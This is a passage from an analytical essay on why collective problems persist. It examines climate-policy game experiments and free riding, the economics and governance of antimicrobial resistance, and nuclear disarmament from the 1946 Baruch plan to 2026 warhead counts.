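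In all these games the players knew the target, so Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when they don't. They put players in groups of ten and let each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip earned each player €0.05, representing the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. Some groups knew that each player would lose €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Most of these groups avoided the loss, and knowing its exact size made little difference. Other groups knew only that the target was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Their contributions collapsed, and the loss was almost certain.

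Cooperation collapsed because uncertainty about the target reduced each player's incentive to contribute. If the target is 150 and the group has 149 chips, the next chip saves its buyer €15. If the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the usual 5 cents, while the chip may cost €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the uncertainty turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. In a follow-up published in 2014, cooperation returned only when Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range to a small band around the true target.

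The real climate resembles the second version of the game. Governments chose the 2°C limit, and no scientist expects a particular disaster at exactly that temperature. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence on tipping points and estimated that the Greenland ice sheet would begin an irreversible collapse between 0.8°C and 3°C of warming. A government can't know whether its own emissions cut will prevent the world from crossing a tipping point.

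Barrett and a colleague also ran a version with public pledges and reviews, modelled on the Paris Agreement. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, players set a higher goal and promised more, but then mostly contributed less than they had promised, and barely more than they would have without the reviews.

If uncertainty does this much damage, buying better information might help. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, simulated a population that plays a similar game in groups of eight and gradually copies the strategies that earn most. Players can pay to learn how many contributors their group needs. When this cost a tenth as much as contributing, groups avoided disaster more often at nearly every level of risk. When it cost as much as contributing,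 they did worse than if nobody could buy information. A player without the information can always contribute just in case, so buying it can save them at most the cost of a contribution.

Sharing the information let groups cooperate at lower levels of risk, but it also tempted players to leave the research to others. False information reduced success, by up to three times as much when it came from the best-connected members of a network. Fernández Domingos and colleagues mention the climate debate, where corporate-funded organisations were the most central members of the network opposing climate action.

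These players are simulated and follow simple rules. For climate change, the cost of information is hardly the obstacle, since research costs very little compared with cutting emissions and governments share the results. The difficulty is that decades of research have not located the tipping points precisely enough. Knowing that the danger is grave does not help much, because the players in the uncertain game also knew what they stood to lose.

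### Conflict within countries

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that free riding explains much less about climate policy than economists assume. On their reading, the theory predicts that governments will match one another's efforts and do little until a treaty restrains free riders. They found only weak evidence for either prediction. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Sweden and Norway followed in 1991, before any climate treaty existed. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

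Some researchers think distributive conflict could explain climate policy at least as well as free riding. Coal miners, carmakers and owners of oil fields stand to lose from climate policy, while solar companies and people exposed to floods stand to gain, and policy changes when power shifts between the two sides. Australia, for example, began charging for carbon in 2012 and stopped two years later, after a change of government. Its incentive to free ride was the same throughout, so free riding can't explain the reversal.

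Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that the theory of collective action does not imply either prediction. The 50 states support their point about the first, because each refuses to cut regardless of what the others do, rather than matching their cuts. Barrett had noted that if each additional tonne of pollution does more damage than the last, a state has less reason to cut once others have cut, so it should do the opposite of matching. The theory doesn't imply complete inaction without a treaty either. A country will make any cuts whose domestic benefits cover their costs, and it is still a free rider if it stops there. The Nordic carbon taxes are therefore compatible with free riding if they were lower than would have been best for the world.

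This reply defends the theory but makes it harder to confirm. Aklin and Mildenberger had complained that free riding and distributive conflict often predict the same behaviour, and a government that does too little is consistent with both. One way to tell them apart is to check whether governments do at least as much as would benefit their own citizens, since free riding gives them no reason to do less.

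Most countries have done less to cut emissions than their own interests would justify. Katharine Ricke and colleagues (2018) estimated that a tonne of CO2 causes $417 of harm worldwide, of which $48 falls on the United States and $86 on India. These figures are very uncertain, but they imply that even a purely selfish United States should make every cut that costs less than $48 a tonne. Many cuts cost less than that. The IPCC estimated in 2022 that measures costing under $20 a tonne could reduce global emissions by roughly a quarter. Burning less coal also makes the air healthier. Ian Parry and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2014) calculated that such local benefits would justify an average carbon price of about $57 a tonne in the 20 largest emitters, even without counting any benefit to the climate. In 2019, the Fund estimated that the actual global average was $2 a tonne.

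Governments also subsidize fossil fuels. According to the International Monetary Fund, they spent $1.3 trillion in 2022 keeping fuel prices below the cost of supply. Free riding doesn't explain these subsidies, because a free rider has no reason to spend its own money making the problem worse. Governments subsidize fuel because low prices are popular and people protest when they lose them. In 2018, France dropped a planned fuel tax increase after weeks of protests by the yellow vests.

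Free riding probably explains why governments would limit mitigation to what serves their own national interest. Most have not done even that much, so domestic political conflict must explain much of the shortfall.

### Power and vested interests

Olson's theory suggests why those who would lose from climate policy so often block it. A coal company may lose most of its value to a climate law, so it hires lobbyists. The citizens who would benefit are far more numerous, but each gains only a little and can leave the campaigning to others. Free riding among citizens therefore helps decide the conflict over climate policy within a country, even if free riding among states does not.

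Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation*, gave power the central role in explaining why emissions had risen by 60 per cent since 1990. The 23 researchers reviewed the literature on nine subjects, including climate governance, the fossil fuel industry, economics, military rivalry and the lifestyles of the rich. Power came up in all nine reviews, though they found no single explanation. They used "power" to mean both the influence of vested interests and habits of thought, such as treating climate change as a purely technical and economic problem, that keep some options off the agenda.

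This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The two lead authors chose the nine subjects, favoured researchers who were good at criticising orthodox views, and ultimately decided which common thread to emphasise. Such a broad concept of "power" is also hard to test, because almost any failure to act can count as an example.

Their figures on inequality are more definite. The richest tenth of the world's people have caused as much as half of all emissions since 1990. People in developed countries emit on average nearly 40 times as much as people in the least developed countries, which already suffer some of the worst effects. The states in Barrett's model are identical, so they all suffer equally from the problem and could all help to solve it, but in the real world those best placed to cut emissions often have the least to fear from climate change.

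Other researchers have measured industry's influence more directly. Robert Brulle (2018) counted over $2 billion spent lobbying the US Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016. Companies that produced or relied on fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms by about ten to one. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) studied the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped US emissions but failed in the Senate in 2010. They used share prices to identify which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, and estimated that lobbying lowered its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. That is a large effect for one industry campaign, but it also suggests that the bill might well have failed without any lobbying.

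The mobilization claim leaves out that warnings also reach those who would lose from mitigation. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming as accurately as anyone, and their forecasts gave the company a reason to resist. Better knowledge of a danger can strengthen both sides of a distributive conflict, and the side with more to lose may respond first.

### How much the future is worth

People who are not yet born cannot lobby. Maggi and Staiger (2022), in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*, model climate policy as a source of two kinds of harm, one that countries inflict on each other and one that present generations inflict on later ones. Governments can deal with the harm between countries by bargaining with each other, but bargaining gives them no reason to deal with the harm between generations, because future people take no part in it. Even a perfectly enforced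 treaty would protect future people only as far as living people cared about them.

Economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. A common formula is *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, where *δ* is the reduction people apply only because something happens later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how much less an extra dollar matters to someone who is richer. Stern chose a *δ* of 0.1 per cent and an *η* of 1 and assumed growth of 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus, writing at about the same time, used a *δ* of 1.5 per cent, an *η* of 2 and growth of about 2 per cent, which gives 5.5 per cent. Preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $250 today at Stern's rate and less than $5 at Nordhaus's.

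Stern put *δ* close to zero because he saw no moral reason to value people less for being born later. Nordhaus replied that a discount rate should match the returns people demand on their investments. Otherwise, he argued, society would spend money on cutting emissions when investing it elsewhere would make future people richer. But this argument holds only if the returns go to the people whom climate change harms, and nobody can guarantee that.

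In models with high discount rates, the optimal policy was to cut emissions slowly. The policy Nordhaus found optimal in the early 1990s would have reduced emissions by only about 10 to 15 per cent compared with doing nothing. He also assumed that warming would do modest damage. In the 2016 version of his model, 3°C of warming reduced world output by 2.1 per cent, roughly one year's growth. A government that trusted these figures could regard climate change as a real but manageable cost.

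Newer estimates of the harm from emissions are mostly higher. Kevin Rennert and colleagues (2022) put the harm from a tonne of CO2 at $185, when the US government was using $51. Much of the increase came from a lower discount rate. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024) studied years in which the whole planet was unusually warm, whereas most earlier work had compared warm and cool years within each country. They estimated that 1°C of global warming reduces world output by 12 per cent, and that a tonne of CO2 does more than $1,000 of harm. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz predicted in *Nature* in 2024 that past and already unavoidable emissions would reduce world income by 19 per cent by the middle of the century, but they retracted the paper in December 2025 after critics found that the results depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan.

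Nordhaus's own model has also changed. In the version he published with Lint Barrage in 2024, the best policy limits warming to about 2.6°C by 2100, which is about the warming projected in UNEP's October 2026 report if countries fully deliver their pledges. Someone who accepts that model could argue that humanity has promised about the right response to a moderate problem, and that climate change is therefore weak evidence against the mobilization claim.

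This defence has some force for the 1990s, when the leading economic models supported a slow start. It is weaker for later years, because governments never adopted even the modest policy those models supported. Nordhaus's 2016 model put the optimal carbon price for 2015 at about $31 a tonne, some fifteen times the world average in 2019. Governments also agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C, so their action has fallen short by their own judgement of what was dangerous.

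High damage estimates also weaken the case for free riding. Bilal and Känzig calculated that climate damage to the United States alone would justify most of the emissions cuts it was considering, whatever other countries did. If this is right, the largest emitters are not in a prisoner's dilemma over these cuts, and their inaction needs some other explanation.

### What people would pay, and what they think others would pay

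A survey by Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) offers some evidence on how ordinary people value the harm from climate change. Overall, 69 per cent of respondents said they would give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight global warming. The share averaged 78 per cent in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 per cent in the richest fifth, where people can most easily afford it and have caused more of the problem.

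One per cent of income is a substantial sum. Stern estimated that stabilising the climate would also cost about 1 per cent of world output. If people meant what they said, they cared enough about the harm to pay much of that cost.

People may be less willing to pay for climate mitigation than they tell interviewers. They don't have to hand over the money they say they would, and they become less generous when the question mentions a specific bill. In a 2018 poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 57 per cent of Americans were willing to pay an extra $1 a month for electricity to combat climate change, but only 23 per cent would pay $40. Washington State leans towards the Democrats, yet its voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. In 2024, however, they voted by a wide margin to keep a law that makes polluters buy permits. By then the law was funding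 buses and other visible projects, which voters stood to lose if they repealed it.

Andre and colleagues also asked people how many of their compatriots would give 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points too low, and people underestimated the figure in all 125 countries. This could matter a great deal if many people are willing to pay only when others do, as players in the threshold games often are. Respondents who expected more of their compatriots were also more willing to contribute themselves, although the survey can't show which caused which. Better evidence comes from a US experiment by some of the same researchers, in which telling people how many Americans were already trying to fight global warming slightly raised donations to a climate charity.

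Information about other people, rather than about the climate, can reduce this obstacle. It would help most within a country, where a government can turn broad support into a tax that everyone has to pay, because no government can do that across countries.

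## Antimicrobial resistance: known since 1945, still short of funded action

Antimicrobial drugs kill bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites or stop them from growing. Antibiotics, which act on bacteria, cure infections and make surgery, chemotherapy and childbirth much safer. Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) puts all of this at risk. Like CO2 in the atmosphere, it builds up through many small decisions, most of which seem reasonable to the people who make them. But a country that acts alone against AMR keeps much of the benefit, which isn't true of a country that cuts its CO2 emissions alone.

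### How resistance arises and spreads

An infection can involve a billion bacteria. Suppose one in a hundred million carries a mutation that lets it survive a drug. The drug then kills all but ten. The immune system usually deals with the survivors, but if it fails and they double every hour, there will be a billion again in just over a day, nearly all of them resistant. The patient can then pass them to other people.

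Bacteria also pass resistance genes to one another, even across species, on small loops of DNA called plasmids. In 2015, researchers in China reported such a gene, *mcr-1*, in bacteria from pigs, meat and hospital patients. It protects bacteria against colistin, an antibiotic that doctors reserve for infections that little else can treat. Within months, laboratories on several continents had also found the gene.

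Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. He feared that once anyone could buy penicillin in a shop, people would take too little of it. In his story, a Mr X treats his sore throat with a dose too small to kill the streptococci but "enough to educate them to resist penicillin". He infects his wife, who develops pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. Fleming blamed Mr X for her death.

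The streptococci in Fleming's example, which cause most bacterial sore throats, still respond to penicillin, but other bacteria soon became resistant, as he had warned. At one London hospital, Mary Barber found that the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14 per cent in 1946 to 59 per cent in 1948.

Weak doses still breed resistance. A falsified antibiotic with too little active ingredient kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, as Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate* explains. But a full dose of a genuine drug also breeds resistance, so even correct use makes antibiotics less effective over time. The drug acts on all the bacteria in the body, so an antibiotic taken for a chest infection also kills harmless gut bacteria, and resistant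 ones take their place.

### Counting the deaths

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) attributed 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to bacterial resistance, meaning that these people would have lived if the usual drugs had worked against their infections. It associated 4.71 million deaths with resistance, meaning that these people would have lived without the resistant infection. The larger number includes the smaller one, along with patients who would have died of their infections even if the drugs had worked. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) mistakenly describes the 4.7 million as additional deaths.

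Both figures come from statistical models, which also cover countries with no data of their own. The range for attributable deaths is 1.00 to 1.28 million.

Yearly deaths caused by resistance have grown slowly from about 1.06 million in 1990, so Health Policy Watch is wrong to report a more than six-fold increase over the past decade. The slow growth is the net result of large changes in opposite directions. Naghavi and colleagues calculated how much each factor, on its own, would have changed the yearly number of associated deaths between 1990 and 2019.

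| Factor | Change in yearly associated deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Larger population | +1,740,000 |
| Older population | +792,000 |
| Lower death rate from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection | −3,090,000 |
| Changes in which infections and bacteria kill people | +46,000 |
| More resistance in those bacteria | +675,000 |
| Total | +163,000 |

Vaccines, clean water and better care prevented more deaths than rising resistance added. Young children benefited most. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths attributable to resistance fell by 60 per cent among children under five but rose by nearly 90 per cent among people aged 70 and over.

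If present trends continue, resistance will cause 39.1 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, with a range of 33.0 to 46.0 million. That is an average of 1.5 million a year, with the annual number reaching 1.91 million in 2050. Associated deaths, which again include those caused by resistance, total 169 million over the same period. Most of the increase comes from population growth and ageing. Adjusted for age, the death rate falls from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050.

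This forecast is about a fifth as high as the best-known one. In 2014, a review that the economist Jim O'Neill led for the British government projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Marlieke de Kraker, Andrew Stewardson and Stephan Harbarth (2016) objected that the figure was based on scenarios with sharply higher rates of infection and resistance, for which there was little evidence. Governments had good reason to doubt that figure, but more than a million deaths a year is still a grave harm.

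### A stock of effectiveness that everyone draws on

A patient who takes an antibiotic gets the whole benefit, while the resistance it causes falls mostly on other people. An unnecessary course therefore seems harmless to both patient and doctor. Katherine Fleming-Dutra and colleagues (2016) estimated that about 30 per cent of antibiotic prescriptions in US clinics and emergency departments were unnecessary. In many countries people can also buy antibiotics without a prescription. According to *Antimicrobial resistance*, from the World Health Organization's Eastern Mediterranean office, many countries regulate sales, but few enforce the rules well.

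Farmers face similar incentives. Antibiotics protect animals in crowded sheds from disease, and small regular doses can make the animals grow faster. The farmer earns more, but the drugs become less effective for everyone.

Some of the harm from resistance falls on the person who took the antibiotics. Céire Costelloe and colleagues (2010) pooled earlier studies and found that the odds of carrying resistant urinary bacteria were 2.5 times as high in the two months after a course of antibiotics. A smaller effect lasted up to a year.

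Countries feel much more of the effect of their own behaviour than individuals do. In the Netherlands and Norway, fewer than 2 per cent of *S. aureus* samples from serious infections resist methicillin, a relative of penicillin. In Greece and Romania, which are subject to many of the same European rules, more than 30 per cent do. Careful prescribing and strict hospital hygiene evidently reduce resistance at home, even when other countries are careless. AMR should therefore be an easier problem than climate change, where a state in the 50-state model receives only a fiftieth of the benefit of its own emissions cut.

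Borders only partly contain resistant bacteria, however. Maris Arcilla and colleagues (2017) tested about 2,000 Dutch travellers before and after trips abroad. Among those who went to southern Asia free of a common type of resistant gut bacteria, 75 per cent came back carrying it. Most lost it within a few months, but some passed it on to others in their household. Free riding between countries probably explains part of the weak response to AMR, but less than it does for climate change.

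### Why a useful new antibiotic can bankrupt its maker

Doctors try to use a new antibiotic as little as possible, so that it still works when older ones fail. As a result, the company that developed it sells very little of it.

Achaogen, a US company, spent some 15 years developing plazomicin, an antibiotic against resistant gut bacteria, with more than $100 million from the US government. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in June 2018 for complicated urinary infections. Achaogen sold less than $1 million worth that year, lost more than $180 million, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion, but the drug sold for less than $20 million at auction. WHO added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines the same year.

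Restraint by doctors was only one of the causes. The regulator refused to approve plazomicin for bloodstream infections, a more valuable use, because there was too little evidence. Achaogen had enrolled only 39 patients in the relevant trial. Recruitment was difficult also because the drug was being developed before many people needed it. Few patients have the resistant infection at any one time, and those who do are often too ill to take part.

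Suppose a reserve antibiotic costs $1 billion to develop and treats 5,000 patients a year for ten years. Ignoring interest and running costs, its maker must earn $20,000 per patient to break even. At $5,000 per patient, it recovers a quarter of what it spent. Raising the price is difficult because US hospitals often receive a fixed sum for each admission and have to pay for an expensive drug out of it. If resistance to older drugs spreads and ten times as many patients need the new one, the drug becomes profitable at $5,000, but no company can count on that before its patent expires.

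Large drug companies have mostly left antibiotic development. WHO counted 90 antibacterial treatments in clinical trials in 2025, down from 97 in 2023, and considered only five of them effective against at least one of the bacteria it ranks as most critical.

Governments can solve this problem by paying for a drug's availability instead of the amount sold, much as a town pays its fire brigade even in years without fires. In 2022, the National Health Service in England agreed to do this for two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam. It pays up to £10 million a year for each drug for up to ten years, regardless of how much doctors prescribe. Britain extended the scheme to the whole country in 2024, paying between £5 million and £20 million a year depending on a drug's value.

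At £10 million a year, a drug earns £100 million (about $125 million) from Britain over a decade. Britain produces roughly 3 per cent of the world's output, so if every country paid the same share of its income, the total would be about $4 billion per drug. That is well above the $1 billion or so that O'Neill's final report proposed as a reward for each valuable new antibiotic. But other countries can benefit from a drug that Britain helps to finance, so they have some reason to free ride. In the United States, a bill that would have set aside billions of dollars for similar contracts expired without a vote on passage in three successive Congresses between 2020 and 2024.

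The British payments show that such a contract is workable, but both drugs were already on the market when the payments began. It is too early to tell whether the scheme has led any company to develop an antibiotic it would otherwise have abandoned.

### People who die for lack of antibiotics

Antibiotics are overused, but many people also get too few of them, so governments can't simply tax or ration them as they can carbon. Ramanan Laxminarayan and colleagues (2016) estimated that universal access to antibiotics could prevent 445,000 pneumonia deaths a year among children under five in 101 countries.

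Antibiotics are overused and scarce in the same places. In India, people easily buy them for a cold. Yet Anant Mishra and colleagues (2025) found a shortage of effective treatment across India and seven other countries, including Brazil and Egypt. About 1.5 million people a year in these countries had infections resistant to carbapenems, a group of powerful hospital antibiotics, and only 7 per cent of them received a drug likely to work.

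The same treatment can save lives and spread resistance. In a trial in Niger, Malawi and Tanzania, Jeremy Keenan and colleagues (2018) gave young children the antibiotic azithromycin twice a year, whether or not they were ill. Mortality was 13.5 per cent lower than among children given a placebo. After two years, Thuy Doan and colleagues found that 12 per cent of treated children in Niger carried pneumococci resistant to this type of antibiotic, compared with 3 per cent of those on placebo. A government that withholds the drug to protect future patients lets some children die whom it would have saved.

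Naghavi and colleagues estimated that giving everyone better care for severe infections and the antibiotics they need would prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, including many from infections that are not resistant. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, which include many of the hardest to treat, would prevent 11 million. Poor countries therefore have much more to gain from better care and access than from new drugs alone.

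WHO therefore tries to change which antibiotics people take, as well as how many. It sorts them into an Access group for common infections, a Watch group that is more likely to drive resistance, and a Reserve group kept as a last resort. Governments have agreed that by 2030, 70 per cent of the antibiotics people use should come from the Access group. In May 2026, Zambia's delegates told the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, that more than half of the country's prescriptions were for Watch antibiotics.

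### Plans, declarations and money

In May 2015, the World Health Assembly adopted a global action plan that asked every country to have a national plan within two years. O'Neill's final report, published in 2016, estimated that an adequate response would cost about $40 billion over ten years and that inaction could cost the world economy $100 trillion by 2050. At a high-level UN General Assembly meeting on AMR that September, governments promised to act but set no numerical targets.

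The promises did not reduce antibiotic use. Eili Klein and colleagues (2024) found that consumption in 67 countries rose by 16 per cent between 2016 and 2023, or about 11 per cent per person. Some of this increase may reflect better access.

Governments adopted targets for 2030 at a second UN meeting in September 2024. The main one is to reduce deaths associated with bacterial AMR by 10 per cent from their 2019 level, which *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) put at 4.95 million. An early draft also called for a cut of at least 30 per cent in the use of antimicrobials in farming, but negotiators replaced this with a promise to reduce use "meaningfully".

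Two years later, WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reported on a survey that 183 countries completed. 173 countries reported having a national plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 42, or 22 per cent, had the necessary money and were fully carrying out their plan.

| Target for 2030 | Latest figure |
| --- | --- |
| 60% of countries have funded national plans | 22% |
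| 80% of countries can test for resistance in bacteria and fungi | 36% |
| Associated deaths 10% below their 2019 level | Attributable deaths forecast to rise 13% between 2022 and 2030 |

To meet the first target, more than 70 other countries would have to fund their plans within four years. Governments assess themselves in this survey, so the true position may be worse. According to ReAct's *Unlocking AMR Financing* (2025), 67 per cent of 177 countries told WHO in 2023 that they were implementing a plan, but only 11 per cent had provided for it in their national budgets. Foreign aid has also become less reliable. In 2025, Britain decided to end the Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories to track resistance in poorer countries.

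Governments have been slow even to set up a panel that would only assess evidence, which is among the least demanding steps they could agree on. A UN advisory group recommended an independent panel in 2019, and the 2024 declaration invited four international organisations to create it in 2025, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)*, gave 10 December 2025 as the planned launch date. But in November 2026, Global Strategy Lab still expected the organisations to establish it "later this year", in *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026).

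Countries agreed on a new global plan in May 2026. It is not legally binding, and it puts more weight on preventing infections. Brazil, Colombia and Indonesia had delayed its adoption for months by objecting to a clause under which companies would share patents and know-how only voluntarily. The countries compromised on a reference to international and national rules, but Britain and Germany still read this wording as keeping sharing voluntary. The dispute was over who should control the remedies, and nobody in it doubted the danger.

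Nigeria is hosting a ministerial meeting in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026 to follow up the UN declaration. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) describes the meeting as long delayed. Under the draft Abuja Compact, governments would recommit to the 2024 goals and include AMR in their ordinary budgets. The conference's *5th Global Ministerial Conference on Antimicrobial Resistance* lists 1,349 registered participants from 69 countries, but 985 of them were from Nigeria. Adebowale-Tambe (2026) reported in *AMR* on 7 December that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had said acknowledging the threat was no longer enough.

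### Farms and hospitals that cut resistance

European farmers have reduced their use of antibiotics. The European Medicines Agency found that antibiotic sales for farm animals in 25 countries, adjusted for the number and size of the animals, fell by 53 per cent between 2011 and 2022. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006, and in 2022 it also restricted their routine use to prevent disease.

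The Netherlands had been one of Europe's heaviest users of antibiotics in farming. In 2009, its government and farming industry set out to halve sales by 2013, and they succeeded. Dutch farms have to report every antibiotic they use, and an independent authority compares each farm with others of its kind. Farmers and vets who use or prescribe unusually large amounts have to change their practices.

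Norway's salmon farmers cut their antibiotic use even further because, as with solar panels, a good enough technology made restraint profitable. They began to vaccinate their salmon, which was cheaper than losing them to disease. They used almost 50 tonnes of antibiotics in 1987 but only about a tonne a year by the mid-1990s, although they were producing far more fish.

Using fewer antibiotics can reduce resistance quickly. In 2017, China banned colistin as a growth promoter in animal feed. Yang Wang and colleagues (2020) found that the share of *E. coli* samples from pigs that were resistant to colistin fell from 34 per cent in 2015–16 to 5 per cent in 2017–18. The share of people carrying *E. coli* with the colistin-resistance gene *mcr-1* fell from 14 to 6 per cent between 2016 and 2019. Other changes may have contributed, but the timing fits the ban well.

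Hospitals have had successes too. In 2004, the British government told English hospitals to halve bloodstream infections with methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and made them publish their figures. Cases fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to fewer than 900 a decade later.

In most of these cases, a government could impose a rule and check whether people followed it, and the changes cost farmers and hospitals fairly little. The European Union can also enforce rules on its members. Elsewhere, opposition to such rules has been stronger. Health Policy Watch reports that farming businesses and vets have opposed efforts by the World Organisation for Animal Health to publish more about drug use and set stricter guidance.

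### Do people know?

Governments have known about antimicrobial resistance for decades. A committee under Michael Swann advised the British government in 1969 to restrict antibiotics in animal feed because of resistance, and the World Health Assembly urged its members to act in 1998.

The public knows much less about resistance. WHO surveyed almost 10,000 people in 12 countries in 2015. Nearly two thirds said that antibiotic resistance could affect them or their families, but just as many thought that antibiotics could treat colds and flu. Three quarters believed that the body, rather than the bacteria, becomes resistant to the drug.

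The danger is hard to see partly because of how deaths are recorded. Naghavi and colleagues point out that international statistics assign each death to one underlying cause. If a cancer patient catches a resistant infection during chemotherapy and dies of it, the death is counted as a cancer death. Jean-Pierre Nyemazi, who heads WHO's work on AMR, contrasted these deaths with those from Covid-19, which everyone could see.

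A defender of the mobilization claim can fairly object that AMR does not test what happens when the public knows the stakes, but there is some evidence on whether telling people helps. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment with about 1,600 English medical practices that prescribed more antibiotics than most. Some received a letter in which England's chief medical officer told them that 80 per cent of practices in their area prescribed fewer. Those practices then prescribed 3.3 per cent fewer antibiotics than practices that got no letter. Leaflets and posters for patients had no detectable effect.

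A French campaign that began in 2002 did better. The national health insurer told the public that antibiotics are "not automatic", trained doctors and promoted rapid tests for sore throats. Elifsu Sabuncu and colleagues (2009) found that winter prescriptions fell by about 27 per cent over five years. The study had no comparison group, and the campaign did more than inform the public, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from people knowing more.

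Affordable remedies were available even without new drugs. Joseph Lewnard and colleagues (2024) estimated that better hospital hygiene, clean water and sanitation, and childhood vaccines could prevent about 750,000 deaths associated with AMR each year in low- and middle-income countries. That is 15 per cent of the 2019 total, compared with the UN target of 10 per cent. Clean water is expensive, but it prevents many other deaths. The response O'Neill proposed, at $40 billion over ten years, would be worth its cost even if his estimate of the damage were a hundred times too high.

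Whether AMR is still getting worse depends on the measure. Bacteria are becoming more resistant and deaths from resistant infections are rising, but people of a given age are less likely to die of one than they were in 1990, mainly because fewer die of infections at all. Much of that progress came from sanitation, vaccination and medical care that governments would have wanted even without AMR. Most countries have done poorly compared with the Netherlands or Norway at keeping their existing drugs effective.

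## Nuclear disarmament: deep cuts, then a standstill

Climate change and antimicrobial resistance do their damage gradually, whereas a nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people within hours. Only the political response to the nuclear danger is slow. This makes failure hard to see, because governments can measure warming year by year, but a world close to an accidental nuclear war may look much like a safe one.

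Nuclear disarmament also differs from antibiotic resistance in that many serious people deny there has been a failure, because they believe nuclear weapons have prevented a third world war, whereas hardly anyone thinks resistant bacteria are beneficial.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons. Only the United States had any, and it had fewer than a dozen. In June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan. An international authority would own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and its inspectors would be free to go anywhere. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

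Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries first banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks within three months, then discussing controls. Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm without knowing what Soviet scientists were building. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

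*Nuclear abolition reverie*, an American essay, blames the plan's failure on Stalin, who opposed intrusive verification and distrusted the United States. He had some reason to distrust it, since the US Navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. But Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945. If he wanted the weapon whatever the Americans did, better safeguards would not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

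### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

The world's stockpile fell from a peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to about 12,187 by the beginning of 2026, a drop of 83 per cent. These estimates come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a table that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. Kristensen and colleagues note that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials like to credit recent treaties.

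New knowledge can't explain that timing, because people understood the danger in 1960 and arsenals grew for another quarter of a century. A million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, many of them demanding a freeze, and such pressure probably made leaders more willing to negotiate. But the deepest cuts came only once the Cold War was ending.

Some of the cuts came without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. No inspectors verified the cuts on either side. The US stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to about 13,700 in 1992.

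Two rivals exercised collective control on a large scale when they got rid of most of the world's nuclear weapons. The table shows the warheads they and others still have, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Usable warheads are those in military stockpiles, and the total also includes retired warheads that await dismantling.

| Country | Usable warheads | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
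| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,745 | 12,187 |

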